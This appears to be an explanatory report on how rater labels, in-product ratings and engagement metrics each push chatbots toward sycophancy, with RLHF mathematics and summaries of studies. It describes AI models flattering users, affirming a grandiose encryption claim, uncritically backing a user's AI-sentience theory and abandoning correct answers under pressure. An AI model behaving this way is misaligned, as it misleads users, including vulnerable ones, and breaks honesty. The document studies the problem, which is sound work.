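# Rater labels, user ratings and engagement metrics as separate sources of approval-seeking in chatbots

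## The three feedback channels and what each one measures

Sycophancy in a chatbot means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. It is the harmful form of approval-seeking, which covers any behaviour a model learned because people responded to it favourably. Companies that build chatbots collect these reactions through three channels. Paid raters compare answers and mark the better one. Users rate the answers they receive, for instance with a thumbs-up. Companies also measure how much and how often people use the product. People often call all three "human feedback", which makes it hard to work out why a particular chatbot flatters people or what would stop it.

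The difference matters a lot when a user brings an unusual belief, meaning a poorly supported one that few other people share. The term covers anything from a grandiose theory to a clinical delusion and is not a diagnosis. A contractor reading about a stranger's theory is in a very different position from the person who has spent three months on it.

### From text predictor to released chatbot

A chatbot begins as a language model trained only to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes an example in which such a model receives the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with stray fragments of web text.

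Developers then fine-tune the model on example responses, written by people or by other models, until it reliably answers in a question-and-answer format. Next, they show people two or more responses to the same prompt and ask them to mark the one they prefer. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred response above the rejected one. Lambert points out that the preferred response only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may be wrong. If both replies agree with a mistaken user, the rater marks the better-written one as preferred even though it repeats the mistake.

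In the reinforcement learning step, the chatbot generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person needs to read the responses, because the reward model replaces the people who made the comparisons. Training strengthens any habit that raises the score, even if no rater had it in mind, so a slight tendency to agree with users can grow.

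Companies now add much to this recipe. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward. Other models generate many of the example responses and some of the comparisons, though Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a withdrawn GPT-4o update, describes a mix of reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the trained model's behaviour.

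A finished candidate model still has to pass evaluation. OpenAI ran its candidates on fixed test sets, had experienced staff talk to them at length, and checked their safety. It then ran an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different model versions and compares the groups' ratings and usage. OpenAI looked at thumbs up and down, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

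Choosing which trained candidate to launch is also a form of selection. Suppose a company trains five candidates without rewarding flattery in any of them. They will still differ a little, by chance, in how much they flatter. If flattery brings users back and the company releases the candidate users return to most, the public gets a model that flatters more than the average candidate.

### Who judges, and what they judge

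A rater label is a judgement by a paid contractor or crowdworker, made outside normal product use, about which of several responses is best. Raters usually follow written guidelines. They often mark on a scale how strongly they prefer one response to another, and developers commonly reduce these ratings to a win or loss. The work is slow and expensive. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with a larger share of the data wasted in the early batches than in later ones.

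An in-product rating is a user's deliberate judgement of a response in their own conversation. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked with one such rating, a heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response. They argue that expert annotators following a company's guidelines may not represent the priorities of everyday users, so companies should learn from users directly. However, this feedback is sparse, since only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart.

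Engagement metrics measure behaviour that users don't intend as a judgement, such as continuing a chat or returning the next day. They cover far more people than ratings do because users don't have to submit anything. They also have to be interpreted, because people continue or abandon conversations for many reasons.

Developers can use either kind of user data to train a user-signal model, which predicts whether a response will lead to a given user action, such as a thumbs-up or another message. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples from real traffic, labeling each response one if it had received a heart and zero otherwise. A useful answer therefore got the same label as a worthless one if the user read it and closed the app without giving it a heart.

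It also matters whether the person who judges a response wrote the prompt. If so, the judgement is author-coupled. In-product ratings are author-coupled by nature. Rater labels may or may not be, and Meta used both kinds for its character chatbots, the AI personas that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes "static" annotation, in which raters read an existing conversation and evaluate its last response, and "interactive-chat" annotation, in which raters hold the conversation themselves and judge each turn as it comes.

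Lambert lists an open question inspired by the researcher John Schulman: should the person who writes a prompt also label the responses, given the worry about sycophancy? Separating the two roles can be impractical because a conversation of several turns has to continue in real time, and it stalls if someone else must judge each response before the writer can go on.

Someone can write a prompt and judge the replies without believing what the prompt says. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. The paper describes those workers as judging in a simulated user role, picking the more helpful response as if the request were their own. In that role, neither a worker's reputation nor their hopes depend on the answer. Judging replies to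 their own prompts may well make workers somewhat more lenient towards agreement, but it does not put them in the position of a user who believes what he typed.

| | Rater label | In-product rating | Engagement metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A paid contractor or crowdworker, usually with guidelines | The user, usually without guidelines | Nobody; the company records what users do |
| Does the judge hold the belief in question? | Rarely, though some raters play the part of a user | Yes, when the user's own belief is the topic | The user may hold it, but gives no verdict |
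| Object of the judgement | Usually a pair of responses, sometimes a single one | One response, or a pair | Anything from one further message to a week or more of use |
| How soon | During a labelling session; developers receive the data in batches over weeks | Usually within moments of the response | From minutes to about two weeks |
| Who is missing | People with a real stake in the answer | Nearly everyone, since few users rate | People who have left, in some measures; effects outside the app, in all of them |
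| Where the signal enters | Reward, choice of training data, launch decision | Reward, choice of training data, launch decision | Mainly choice of training data and launch decision |

The last row, choice of training data, covers a step between the reward and the launch. In rejection sampling, developers generate many responses to real prompts, score them, and keep the best as examples for the next round of fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues used predictions of a thumbs-up and of a further message in this ranking, but found such predictions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Retention, whether people are still using a product after some time, is even harder to use as a reward because it is so far removed from any single response. Han and colleagues warn that such very long-term signals are much more difficult to model. Retention still indirectly influenced which rating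 they used as a training reward. They chose the heart over the thumbs-up partly because it correlated more strongly with whether users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day.

Which people are missing from engagement data also depends on the formula. Nie and colleagues measure "breadth", the average number of periods in a week in which each user was active, and "depth", the average amount of engagement among users who had any. Someone who quits before the week begins lowers breadth but is not counted in depth.

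### Cases on the border

ChatGPT and other products sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. The user compares a pair, as a rater does, but in the middle of their own conversation, so the choice belongs with in-product ratings. Lambert notes that, depending on the application, these choices may be used to train future models or only to evaluate them; the user sees the same screen either way.

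Public voting sites are harder to classify. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the site, explains that it uses pairwise votes because a consistent grading rubric is hard to set across so many people. The French government runs a similar service, described in *compar:IA* (2026). Its users can react to individual messages as well as vote on the whole conversation, and they learn which models they were talking to only after giving feedback.

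Votes on both sites come from the people who wrote the prompts, who are unpaid and follow no guidelines, so the votes are more like in-product ratings than rater labels. But the setting differs from ordinary use because people come to compare models. They may give two anonymous systems a riddle or a coding task, rather than the private theory they would share with a chatbot they talk to every night. The votes affect a chatbot's training only if a developer chooses to train on them.

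A user's next message is better classed as an engagement metric than as a rating, because a person may send one to complain, to repeat a question the chatbot misunderstood, or to argue. Nie and colleagues define continuation as a further message within ten minutes of the response, reasoning that people continue when content engages and satisfies them. Han and colleagues list continuation as a form of user feedback alongside thumbs. They call the heart emoji an "implicit" signal, but it is a rating, since users press and hold a message and pick the heart on purpose.

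### One claim, two replies

An invented case illustrates the differences. A man tells a chatbot that he has found a formula that breaks all encryption. He has tried it on small numbers and it works every time.

In the affirming reply, the chatbot tells him this could be among the most important discoveries in the history of mathematics and offers to draft a letter to a security agency. In the correcting reply, it explains that many methods work on small numbers, but one common type of encryption uses numbers hundreds of digits long. It also says that no formula can break a properly used one-time pad (a random key as long as the message, used once), and suggests a published test number he could try that evening.

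A rater label comes from a contractor who reads the exchange with both replies side by side. If the guidelines stress accuracy and she knows some cryptography, or looks it up, she picks the correction. If she can't judge the mathematics, she relies on tone and clarity and may pick the warmer reply. Either way, she loses nothing if the user is wrong. Her label helps train the reward model, along with many thousands of others, and weeks later it affects the answers that every user gets.

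With an in-product rating, the man rates the reply himself, and he normally sees only one. He might give the affirming reply a thumbs-up, and the correcting reply a thumbs-down or, more likely, no rating. Under the coding that Han and colleagues used for hearts, a correction that he reads, accepts and acts on without leaving a reaction counts as a zero.

The ten-minute continuation measure may not distinguish the two replies, because it counts both his asking what to do next after the affirmation and his arguing after the correction. A difference could appear over the week. If encouraged, he might come back each evening to extend the theory, whereas after the correction he might try the test number, see the formula fail, and have no further reason to open the app. But the correction might also lead him to trust the chatbot for being honest with him and use it for other things. In an A/B test,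 the company would attribute his week of use to the model version he happened to get, without anyone needing to read the conversation.

### The source of the data and the quality it rewards

These distinctions concern who supplied the judgement, which is easy to confuse with the quality the judge was supposed to reward. Paid raters can judge how engaging a response is as well as how accurate it is. For Meta's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues asked trained annotators to rank pairs of responses by their "engaging-ness" and used these labels as the primary reward signal. It is equally feasible for a product to ask its users whether an answer turned out to be correct.

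In the encryption case, the same contractor comparing the same two replies might choose the correction if asked which is more accurate, and the affirmation if asked which would make her want to keep talking. Replacing users with paid raters would not help much if the raters were asked the second question. Raters may also depart from their instructions. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional crowdworkers follow the preferences in their guidelines or their own.

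Published comparisons rarely separate the two. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude from three datasets that measured preference depends on who is asked, which examples they see and what judgement they are asked to make. The datasets differ in all three respects. HH-RLHF used crowdworkers in a simulated role, Chatbot Arena used volunteers who brought their own prompts and had no rubric, and Community Alignment used annotators from five countries in a project designed to study diverse values. When one dataset favours agreement more than another, the difference could come from the people, the prompts or the question they were asked, and the comparison alone cannot show which.

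## How a small preference for agreement becomes a trained habit

Training can turn a slight preference for agreement in the feedback into a strong habit in the chatbot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, ICML 2026) shows mathematically when this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the sequence of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning described above. The core of the mathematics takes the reward as given, so it applies to rater labels and also to in-product ratings that a company turns into a score.

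### From comparisons to a score

Many reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the chance that a rater prefers y to another response y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Developers use this formula to fit the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

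The fitted scores average the judgments of all the raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, whereas a consistent bias in one direction remains even if the raters work independently. Their paper is about the effect of stress on raters, which they propose as a hypothesis to test, but the same reasoning applies to a bias towards agreement. Collecting more labels from the same kind of rater would measure that bias more precisely without removing it.

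### How optimisation multiplies the lean

The next step adjusts the chatbot to score highly without moving too far from where it started. Shapira and colleagues use the standard objective, which is to choose the model π that maximises

(average reward under π) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π_base is the model before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets the strength of optimisation: the larger it is, the less the objective penalises movement. This problem has an exact solution:

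new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its score. Z is the number that makes the resulting probabilities add up to one.

Now let A equal 1 if a response agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for any one prompt,

change in the chance of agreeing = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

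The covariance is taken over the old model's responses. It is positive if agreeing responses have a higher average e^(βr) than correcting ones. Because A takes only two values, the right-hand side also equals p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z, where p is the old model's probability of agreeing, and M₁ and M₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting responses.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the expression reduces to roughly β × p(1 − p) × Δ. Here Δ is the reward gap, the average reward for responses that agree with the user minus the average for responses that correct him. Light optimisation therefore makes the model agree more if the gap is positive and less if it is negative.

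Heavier optimisation can reverse this, because e^(βr) gives much more weight to rare high scores. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. For example, suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 99 in 100 corrections score 0 and the other scores 10. The average gap is 0.9 in favour of agreement. If a model initially agrees 20% of the time, its agreement rate rises to 21.4% at β = 0.1 but falls to 0.3% at β = 1, where the rare high-scoring correction outweighs all the other responses.

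In the simplest case, all agreeing responses share one score and all corrections share another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(βΔ), where Δ is the gap between the two scores. If raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a Δ of about 0.2. With that same rater preference, a model that initially agrees 20% of the time would reach 23.4% at β = 1, 40.5% at β = 5 and 65% at β = 10.

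### Mixing rater labels with user ratings

The same arithmetic applies when a company combines two channels. As an invented example, take β = 1 and a model that agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, so its odds of agreeing are 1 to 4. Suppose the reward from rater labels has a gap of −1, which favours correction, and the reward from user ratings has a gap of +2, which favours agreement. If the company trains on a weighted sum of the two rewards, the gaps combine with the same weights.

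| Weight on user ratings | Combined gap | Chance of agreeing after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 8.4% |
| One quarter | −0.25 | 16.3% |
| One third | 0 | 20.0% |
| One half | +0.5 | 29.2% |
| All | +2 | 64.9% |

Training on rater labels alone cuts agreement by more than half. Training on an equal mix of rater labels and user ratings raises agreement above its starting level, even though the raters favour correction as strongly as before. The effect changes from a decrease to an increase when user ratings have one third of the weight.

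The tipping point depends on the sizes of the gaps. If the user-rating gap were +5, a weight of one sixth would be enough to cancel the raters' influence. A gap also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every user-rating score doubles the user-rating gap. So a company that says ratings make up only a small part of the reward tells readers little unless it also gives the gap on prompts where users are wrong.

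### Picking the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, they generate N responses and keep the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling picks training examples in much the same way. Shapira and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection changes the chance of agreeing by N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where A is 1 if a response agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and U is the share of the old model's responses that it matches or outscores.

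When the highest-scoring of several sampled responses is chosen, only the ranking matters, so a small difference in score has the same effect as a large one. In the extreme case where every agreeing response outscores every correction, a model that agrees in 20% of its samples would have an agreeing response chosen 36% of the time with two samples, 59% with four and 83% with eight.

### Why the feedback might favour agreement

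Shapira and colleagues define a statistic for labeller bias that connects the reward gap to human judgement. For a given prompt, they pair every agreeing response with every correcting one, convert the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response into log-odds, and average the results. If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula, this average equals the reward gap that a perfectly fitted reward model would learn.

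The learned reward can favour correction even when agreeing responses win most comparisons, because it depends on the average log-odds of winning rather than the number of wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds is −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction. A survey showing that raters usually pick agreement would therefore not establish whether training favours it.

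Preferences may also not fit any single scale of scores. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the bias statistic is +0.316 but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward has a gap of −0.066. They also prove that a positive bias still produces a positive gap if it is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on such pairs.

This bias is towards whatever the user has said. If one user claims that a tax cut would raise revenue and another claims that it would not, raters could favour the reply that agrees in each case. A dataset balanced between the two sides of a debate can therefore still teach a model that agreement earns reward.

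Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favor agreement. The first is that an agreeing reply can seem more supportive or spare the user embarrassment, which may appeal even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. They cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. The second is that a rater who shares the user's mistaken belief marks the correction as wrong.

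If raters' preference for answers that agree with their own views matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. Their experiments use reward models that are already trained, and never vary whether the prompt's author or someone else supplied the labels. The three preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared can't settle the question either, because they differ in several other ways.

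The conjecture seems most plausible for unusual beliefs. Many people think muscle turns into fat without exercise, so a separate rater may well make the same mistake as the user. But if a user believes he has broken all encryption, hardly any separate rater will share that belief.

### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in three public reward models trained on human comparisons: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), OpenLLaMA-3B and Beaver-7B. They took their prompts from SycophancyEval, a test set built from factual question sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In others, the chatbot has already answered and the user replies that the answer doesn't seem right.

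For each prompt, the experiment compared 64 responses generated under an instruction to support the user's position with 64 generated under an instruction to put accuracy first. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward-model score. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

So on most prompts, these reward models did not favour agreement. The estimate for the remaining prompts also has weaknesses. The two instructions may have changed the tone of the responses as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. At least one prompt had no error to correct, since it asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue. The largest reward model is much smaller than those behind many commercial chatbots.

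They next checked whether the measured gap predicts if a chatbot will agree more or less. They generated responses with a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, and used the same reward models for best-of-N selection. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. They plot these changes as curves but don't state their average size. This is good evidence for the sign rule, but the result is partly built in because the same reward model both sorted the prompts into the two groups and picked the responses.

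A version of the same Llama model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users more often across the full set of prompts. That is a little surprising if the gap was negative on most prompts. A minority of large positive gaps could outweigh many small negative ones, or that version's training may have used a different reward from those measured.

### How closely real training follows the formula

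The theory assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data and an optimiser that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot under heavy optimisation can learn to exploit those mistakes. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that this could change the predicted effect.

The theory also assumes a fixed reward, whereas companies collect new feedback as their models change. If each round started from the previous round's model with the same gap of +0.5, three rounds at β = 1 would take a model from 20% agreement to 53%. But users might tire of flattery or come to expect it, and the gap would then change from round to round.

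Treating agreement as yes-or-no is another simplification. A chatbot may tell the man with the encryption formula that his idea is intriguing and deserves an expert's attention, which neither endorses nor corrects it. The covariance theorem still holds for a graded measure of agreement, but the simple rule about odds does not. Someone also has to judge how much endorsement that reply contains, and the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues propose as a remedy requires the same judgment.

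In tests on openly documented models, preference training sometimes raised sycophancy and sometimes lowered it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already there after fine-tuning on example responses, and Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not its main cause.

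Percentage points can understate a change when a model already agrees most of the time, because multiplying the odds by a given factor moves the percentage less near 0% or 100% than near 50%. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, preference training raised Tülu 3's score from 84.8% to 92.0%, which is only about seven points but roughly doubled the odds of agreeing. The rise from 20% to 29.2% in the mixing example is larger in points but multiplies the odds by only 1.65.

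*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate at which OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer after a user objected rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. In about half of the training pairs, the preferred response came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Language models rather than human raters supplied the preference pairs for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so these results reveal little about human preferences.

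When Blank and colleagues trained only on pairs of this kind, the rate reached 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses counted as better, it dropped to 0.6%. Only 11 examples in the dataset (0.004%) involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model wrongly giving in. Training can therefore push a model towards agreement without any judge choosing agreement, if the better-written responses happen to come from a more sycophantic model.

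The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful objections, and found that the same stage raised OLMo 3's rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

### When the model almost never agrees at the start

The factor p(1 − p) matters most for bizarre claims. Suppose a man announces in his first message that he has broken all encryption, and the starting model affirms such a claim once in a thousand times. With a gap of +0.5 and β = 1, the odds of affirming it rise by the same factor of 1.65 as before, but the chance rises only from 0.1% to about 0.17%, an extra 650 affirmations per million such messages. βΔ would have to be almost 7 to raise the chance to 50%. If the model never affirms the claim, a gap of any size has no effect, because the odds being multiplied are zero.

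Practical training has the same problem because it can only reinforce responses the model produces. If a developer samples eight responses to such a message, fewer than 1 in 100 batches will contain an affirming one. So if a chatbot readily endorses an outlandish claim in reply to a first message, a modest reward for agreement on such messages probably isn't the only reason. The model probably either endorsed such claims fairly often before this training or learned to from training on other prompts.

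Models start with very different rates of inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished chatbots claims written to invite it, covering facts, morals, the user's self-image, the user's work and the nature of AI. When the user seemed hostile to disagreement and there was no earlier conversation, the rate was 0.1% for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus and 69.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Not all these claims were bizarre, but the range shows that the same reward gap could affect two models very differently in a later round of training.

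The starting rate can also change during a conversation. In the theory, the prompt includes everything before the reply, so p can be different at turn 40 than at turn 1. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a long conversation with the same invented user before the claim, Claude 4.6 Opus's rate rose from 0.1% to 3.0%. A gap of +0.5 would raise a 3.0% rate to about 4.9%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell to 63.0%, and the average over all 14 models barely changed.

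*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked models' positions over five turns of pressure from a simulated user. The position stayed the same in only 31.5% of conversations, although some of the changes were away from the user's view. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) includes a conversation in which a user comes to believe he is developing a new theory of AI sentience. The model, Qwen 3 32B, hedges at first about whether it is conscious. As the user keeps pushing, it begins to support his beliefs uncritically, even after he mentions that his family is worried. This is a single example, but it shows how a chatbot can come to agree with a claim it initially resisted, which gives a reward for agreement much more agreement to reinforce.

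Training on ordinary prompts could also raise the starting rate for bizarre ones. Shapira and colleagues' formula treats each prompt separately, so it assumes that learning to agree about muscle and fat doesn't affect replies about encryption, but a chatbot uses the same network for both. OLMo 3 learned to abandon correct answers by training on data that contained no examples of this behavior, which suggests that the habit can spread well beyond the prompts used in training. Blank and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how far the habit spreads to grandiose theories or claims that a chatbot is conscious.

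## What paid raters reward

A paid rater reads a prompt or a longer conversation, compares the replies and records which is better by the standard in her instructions, such as helpfulness, accuracy or engagement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that she works in a managed production system, where recruitment, training, pay and task design can affect her choices. The resulting dataset usually contains the prompt, the replies and the label. It seldom shows how long she had been working or what she had read that day, and the label doesn't show whether she checked the user's claim or guessed.

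The raters' task also varies between projects. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the role of the user, while Community Alignment's annotators compared four replies at a time. Raters on either project may have to judge claims they know little about. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) lists limited time among the reasons raters make mistakes.

### Early evidence from Anthropic

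Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to study in detail whether raters prefer agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or less assertive. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from those features. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

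Replies that matched the user's beliefs, biases or preferences won more often when the other features were held constant. Matching was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped a reply win. Each feature had a small effect, changing the chance of winning by at most about six percentage points. A reply with a 56% chance of winning leads by about 0.24 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

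Yang and colleagues complain that later papers widely repeated this explanation for sycophancy without testing it further. The matching feature is also very broad, since it covers both replies that follow a user's taste in poetry and replies that repeat a user's mistake. The regression therefore shows that raters liked replies that fitted the user, but not how often they rewarded agreement with something false.

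Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which learned helpfulness from human labels and harmlessness from AI labels. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies were less likely to adopt the user's wrong answers or repeat the user's misattributions of famous poems. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat misattributions and to tailor its feedback on an argument to whether the user liked the argument.

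In a further experiment, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. For each misconception, the researchers wrote a short correction and had a model write a longer one with an explanation. To get a persuasive reply that agreed with the user, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with a misconception higher than a short correction without reasons 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreement higher 45% of the time.

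Sharma and colleagues also showed the agreeing replies and the explained corrections to crowdworkers, with five people judging each pair. These workers didn't hold the misconception and couldn't use the internet. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had expected independent judges to be more reliable than users who believed the claim, but they didn't test any such users.

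"Hard" here means that Claude 2 assigned the misconception a fairly high probability of being true. A claim to have broken all encryption would probably count as easy, but a private theory full of invented terms gives a rater little to check, and a fluent reply supporting it might persuade her. The persuasive replies in this experiment were much more polished than those raters normally see, so the results may overstate how often ordinary labelling goes wrong.

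### Agreement with users who are right and wrong

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a team at Meta, tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. That left 18,060 graded instances from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment, for a total of 41,783. They split each four-way choice in Community Alignment into pairs, which gave 32,891 comparisons. Community Alignment shows the least preference for agreement of the three datasets, but three of the researchers had helped to create it.

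Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview did the main grading. It rated how well the evidence supported each claim, then placed the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flagged a reply for inappropriate agreement if the reply didn't challenge a claim that needed correcting.

To validate the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 replies, discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The grader matched the majority on 275 replies (92%). In all 24 mismatches, it flagged a reply that the majority thought acceptable. On another 99 examples, it matched the agreed judgement of five experts 92.9% of the time.

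Those figures are for the yes-or-no flag. Judging which of two replies is more agreeable is harder. When the team tried three AI graders on this, any two of them gave the same answer on only 54–61% of pairs, but all three found that preferred replies were more agreeable on average in every dataset.

The main measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of +10.6 percentage points. The gap was +8.6 in Chatbot Arena and +1.5 in Community Alignment.

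Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for more agreeable replies as weak, partly because both replies in many pairs were equally agreeable. Excluding these ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

Raters' preference for agreement is partly reasonable, because a chatbot that disputes something true is unhelpful. When only one of two replies challenged the user without good reason, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the other reply 59% of the time, and Chatbot Arena's voters chose it 74% of the time.

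Pairs in which only one reply showed inappropriate agreement are better evidence about sycophancy. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers picked the agreeing reply 58% of the time, Chatbot Arena's voters 55% and Community Alignment's annotators 50%. A preference of 55% is small, but strong optimisation can magnify it considerably. However, these pairs made up only about 15% of HH-RLHF's comparisons, and people may have picked the agreeing reply for other reasons, such as its clarity.

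### Which claims raters prefer to see affirmed

The gap depends heavily on what the user claims. A positive number in the table means raters tended to prefer the more agreeable reply.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
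| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Unsupported, about the user himself | Too few | Too few | −7.7 |

HH-RLHF's crowdworkers clearly preferred responses that agreed with the user when the user was right about a fact, but had hardly any such preference when the user was wrong about morals or relationships. This counts against the idea that they simply liked agreement.

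Paid raters preferred agreement on contested claims about AI, including claims about a chatbot's feelings, consciousness, abilities and supposed special bond with the user. Informed people disagree about these claims, so a good reply would explain both sides. A rater who picks the more agreeable reply rewards the chatbot for leaning towards what the user already thinks, though she isn't necessarily endorsing a falsehood.

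Bhattacharjee and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, and include any category with more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, chance alone would typically shift the gap by about seven points. Community Alignment's small negative numbers could therefore easily reflect no preference, but the +23.4 in Chatbot Arena is too large to dismiss as chance.

Despite its low average, Community Alignment does not consistently reward correction. Its American annotators favored agreement with invalid factual claims (a gap of +10.1) but not with contested claims about the user (−14.2).

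Raters also seem to take into account how open the user is to disagreement. Someone convinced that he has made a great discovery, for example, may not welcome doubt. When the user seemed closed to disagreement, the gap on contested claims was +19.5 in HH-RLHF, +18.8 in Chatbot Arena and +6.2 in Community Alignment. Perhaps raters think a gentle reply is more helpful to a defensive user, or perhaps they simply give the user what he is asking for.

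In HH-RLHF, the overall gap fell from 12.5 points on low-stakes claims to 2.9 on high-stakes ones, while in Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3. This may be because crowdworkers become more careful when a bad answer could hurt someone, whereas people asking about their own serious problems want support. But the datasets contain different high-stakes questions, which alone could explain the difference.

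### What the contrast with Chatbot Arena shows

Chatbot Arena is a useful contrast because its voters judge answers to their own prompts. If Shapira and colleagues are right that this strengthens the preference for agreement, its gaps should be larger than in paid data. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap is 20 points larger than in HH-RLHF. This is plausible, since people describing a quarrel usually want to hear that they were in the right.

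The pattern doesn't hold for valid facts or contested claims about AI, where the two datasets are within about a point of each other. If people generally liked agreement much more when they had written the prompt themselves, the datasets should have differed there too.

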